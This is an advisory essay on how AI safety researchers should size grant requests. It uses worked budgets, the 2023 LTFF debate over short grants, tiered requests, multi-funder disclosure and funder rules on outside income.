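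## What goes wrong when a grant is too small, and how to prevent it

Suppose the researcher with the $99,200 budget feels awkward about asking for so much, requests only the $54,000 of living costs, and gets it. The experiments cost the same as before, and the researcher still owes tax.

| Step | Amount left |
|---|---|
| Grant | $54,000 |
| Less equipment, compute and travel ($16,000) | $38,000 |
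| Less tax at 25% ($9,500) | $28,500 |
| Less a year of health insurance ($7,200) | $21,300 |

At $4,500 a month, $21,300 covers less than five months of a twelve-month project. The 25% tax rate is a bit high for a stipend this small. Federal tax on $38,000 would be about $6,500, or 17%, so in a state with no income tax the money would last 5.4 months.

Doing 60 runs instead of 120 frees $4,236, which after tax pays for only about three weeks of living costs. Cutting compute, the laptop and conferences entirely would make the grant last 7.4 months but leave no way to do the project.

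The researcher could fill the gap with side work, but would need to earn $43,600 before tax. At $50 an hour, that takes 872 hours, or almost 17 hours a week all year. In a 40-hour week, that leaves about 23 hours for research.

The researcher also has to start looking for the next grant sooner. The LTFF's average wait in 2023 was two months. With a wait that long, the researcher would have to apply before the end of the third month, with at most a quarter of the runs done. The full budget has no reserve for the wait either, but it lets the researcher apply in September or October, when most of the results are in. A two-month reserve would add $13,600 to the request.

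JJ Hepburn closed AI Safety Support, the organisation Hepburn ran, after it ran out of money while waiting to hear from the LTFF. *Uncommon career advice* describes how Hepburn lost sleep over the decision and over when it would be polite to send another email. By the end, even a yes would have come too late, because Hepburn no longer wanted to be running the project when it next needed funding. A donor who could have paid for a year had also held back, assuming that the LTFF was silent because it had concerns, when it was actually short of money.

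### The 2023 argument over short grants

*Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023) reported that the fund had only about $993,000 in reserve on July 3, roughly one month's spending. At the time, 40% of fundable grants were on hold, and Bergal expected to make several of them after a round of fundraising.

In August 2023, Zhang and Parikh asked the public for about $2.7 million for the LTFF over six months (*LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*). Parikh guessed that $100 then was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later, though he called this mostly a gut impression. Tyler Maule, a donor, found the implied interest rate implausible. Most of the waiting grants seemed to him to be stipends for 6 to 12 months, so he asked why the fund couldn't pay half of each now and run another round in three months,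 when larger donors might have arrived.

An LTFF manager said that life on a 12-month grant was "already quite rough". The manager expected that on three-month grants, many people would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. Project leads would struggle to hire anyone, and might not even be able to fund a graduate student for part of a semester.

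Maule agreed that paying everything upfront was better for each grantee. But as a donor, he would rather fund 14 researchers in instalments than 10 of similar quality upfront. On those numbers, instalments produce more work in total if each researcher gets more than 10/14, or about 71%, as much done as they would if paid upfront. Someone who spends four weeks of every three months looking for work is already slightly below that. Nobody in the discussion had measured how much time grantees would lose. The manager also doubted the 40% increase from 10 researchers to 14, because the fund couldn't plan around money that a donor had not yet promised.

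The argument was about how long grants should last, so it supports asking for enough money only by inference. A researcher whose one-year grant runs out after five months has to look for work, much like one whose grant was for five months. The underfunded researcher may be worse off, because they promised a year of results and have no second payment scheduled. The inference is weaker for researchers with savings, who could get through the year anyway.

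Part-funding also takes more of grantmakers' time, which some funders now find scarcer than money. In May 2026 a team leader at Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. The $45,200 missing from the underfunded request is about 0.15% of $30 million. Splitting one annual grant into four would mean three extra decisions, which makes Maule's proposal less attractive to a funder short of grantmakers' time than it was to the LTFF in 2023.

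### Mowshowitz on low pay

When Mowshowitz assessed applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, other recommenders paid a lot of attention to whether salaries were too high. He saw the appeal of getting two similar projects for the price of one, but he worried more that non-profit pay was too low to attract the best people, or to let them work at full productivity without constantly watching their expenses. He thought this was especially true in AI, where many of those involved could work for AI companies instead.

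His example was Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for seeing early how much AI would improve with scale. Mowshowitz thought Gwern had sacrificed a lot of productivity by living "absurdly cheaply". In Branwen and Patel's *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Gwern said that he had $900 to $1,000 a month from supporters, plus savings from early Bitcoin. He lived in the middle of nowhere without health insurance, and when his bedroom floor began to collapse, he propped it up with scrap wood. He hadn't moved to San Francisco mostly because he lacked the money, and would have gone "in a heartbeat" for $50,000 to $100,000 a year. Readers gave him a six-figure sum over the few years after the interview, and from May 2025 he spent much more time in the area.

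Gwern's case illustrates under-asking well. He had been too proud to advertise his donation page much, and the money arrived soon after he mentioned a figure. The case is weaker evidence that a low income hurts productivity, since he did the work that made him famous on a tiny income and said he didn't much mind living that way because he spent all his time reading. He also warned other writers not to copy him, because he had been lucky with his health and with Bitcoin.

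### Offering more than one amount

An applicant who is unsure how much a funder will pay can make a tiered request, listing two or more funding levels and what each would pay for. Michael Aird (2021) suggested this in *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, while he was a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF. In his example, an applicant says they most need $3,000 for a laptop, but that $10,000 would also pay for another useful project, and explains why. Aird wrote the post quickly and stressed that it was not official, though he thought most of the other managers would agree with it.

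The lowest level should be a smaller project at proper pay. For the language-model experiments, the request could look like this:

| Level | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Six months, 60 runs, equipment, one conference | $51,000 |
| Full | Twelve months, 120 runs, equipment, two conferences | $99,200 |
| Full, with higher pay | The same project with a $105,000 stipend | $122,600 |

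The minimum consists of a $40,800 stipend, $5,000 for compute, $1,750 for travel, the full $2,500 for equipment and a 10% contingency on the project costs. This is $3,000 less than the $54,000 grant that ran out in May, but it is enough to pay for all the promised work.

But six months has to be enough to learn something. If the researcher needs 100 good runs to detect an effect, 50 may show nothing, so the minimum grant should fund a different, smaller question. A short grant is still often a sensible start for newcomers. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Any tips on applying for EA funding?* (Eevee, 2024) that a first independent project is unlikely to produce important research, and that most of its value lies in building skills and testing whether the work suits the person. Aird also mentions pilots, and grants that pay for a few weeks of planning before a larger application.

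If an applicant names a low figure, the funder may choose it. One grantmaker wrote that a decent fraction of applicants already offered several budgets, but worried that some would feel unable to refuse a funder and would accept deals they would rather turn down. Applicants should therefore include only budgets they would be glad to accept.

Aird described an application as the start of a dialogue, in which managers would probably suggest a smaller version of a good project before rejecting it. By April 2022 he was warning that funders might quickly reject an unclear application without giving feedback. Applicants are therefore safer spelling out the funding levels than waiting for a funder to ask.

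### Applying to several funders

Aird recommended applying to more than one funder and telling each about the others, and Parikh gave the same advice in the 2024 discussion. Aird knew of a grantee whom both his fund and Open Philanthropy had approved for different amounts, and the two funders simply worked out who would pay for what.

An individual could now apply to both the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons, which plans a funding round roughly every three months. According to *Closing the LTFF*, funders who back the same project on Lightcone Commons split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

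Disclosure also prevents trouble later. In a 2025 copy of its policy for career grantees, Open Philanthropy said that by default people could not keep two grants for the same purpose over the same period. A grantee who received a second grant had to return the overlapping part of the first, unless the other funder confirmed directly that it meant to supplement the first grant. Someone who has $54,000 from one funder and is offered the missing $45,200 by another should get that confirmation before accepting.

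If applicants know why another decision is late, Hepburn's experience suggests telling funders the reason so that they don't mistake the delay for a bad verdict. Hepburn would also set a personal deadline and withdraw the application the day after it passed. This ends the uncertainty but gives up a chance of funding, so it makes most sense for someone who has to answer another offer.

### When the award is smaller than the request

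Hepburn advises grantmakers to "Fully fund or reject", because a funder who underfunds a project to see how it goes may then be disappointed when it goes badly. But one grantee told a grantmaker that they would much rather receive 30% of a request than nothing.

A grant for 30% of the request can be useful if the project can shrink. For the $99,200 project, that is just under $30,000, which would cover the laptop and about three and a half months of properly paid research, but far less than the whole year. An award of $60,000 would pay for about seven months, with 70 runs and one conference. Before accepting, the researcher can send the funder that revised plan and ask whether it is still worth funding. Some grants allow a lot of flexibility and others very little, according to Aird, so the researcher should ask before dropping experiments.

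Shortening the project is better than cutting pay, because people who work a full year on lower pay will still take side jobs and start job-hunting early.

A researcher who discovers the gap only after starting should ask for a top-up immediately and attach the revised figures. The Coefficient Giving team leader explained that staff can't look into new funding needs for every grantee every few months, particularly when they made a grant recently. That comment was about organisations, but an individual should expect a top-up to take as long as a new application and make sure the current money will last until the answer comes.

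### Reporting other income

The 2025 policy also explains how Coefficient Giving may change a career grant when the grantee reports other income. A grantee who takes a full-time job before the grant ends normally returns the money for the remaining time. If the grantee joins a temporary paid programme, the funder normally pauses the grant and extends it afterwards by up to six months in total, without adding money.

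Every 40 hours of part-time work extends the grant period by one week. In the funder's example, a person with $30,000 for six months of full-time study takes a job for 20 hours a week during the last two months. They can study for a seventh month to make up the hours, or stop on time and return $5,000.

Because of this rule, side work is a poor way to make up for asking for too little. The 872 hours of side work that the underfunded researcher needs would extend the grant by about 22 weeks, and living expenses for those weeks would add nearly $26,000 after tax. An applicant who expects to work part-time should say so in the application and request money only for the hours left for research.

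Small donations may be easier to combine with grants. In *Please support this blog (with money)* (2024), the Aceso Under Glass blogger, who has lived partly on grants, doubted that any grantmaker would pay enough to cover disability insurance. The blogger hoped to persuade grantmakers that readers' donations paid for time lost to medical problems and so should not reduce a grant. But the blogger expected grantmakers to stop funding most of the work if the blog earned enough, at a wild guess $200,000 a year, and would not have blamed them.

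### Padding and inflated plans

A request can also be too large. Simple padding is fairly easy to spot in an itemized budget. If the researcher lists $20,000 for compute, a reader can multiply 120 runs by 20 hours per run and $3.53 per hour, add the API fees, and get half that.

An inflated plan is harder to catch because the larger sum pays for real work, which the applicant may have added only because the form seemed to invite it. In *Grant applications and grand narratives*, Elizabeth (2023) described applying for a grant to review the research on stimulants. The form led Elizabeth to add a protocol that people could use to test medication on themselves. Elizabeth would have been delighted for someone else to develop the protocol but didn't want to do that work, and removed it before submitting.

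Elizabeth blamed questions about expansion for most of this, but accepted that "what would you do with more money?" is important to ask many projects. The post mainly criticized a different question, about a project's impact on the world, which Elizabeth thought pushed applicants to exaggerate. Parikh, speaking for himself, replied that most applicants seemed to read the impact question as simply asking what consequences they expected. Stuart Buck, a former grantmaker at the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, agreed with Elizabeth and thought such questions rewarded people who were good at "bullshitting".

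Aird's advice to consider what a bigger project could achieve creates some of the same temptation. An applicant can resist it by asking, for each level of a tiered request, whether they would be pleased to get that money and have to do the work. If the project needs only $99,200, the applicant can say so in answer to the question about more money.
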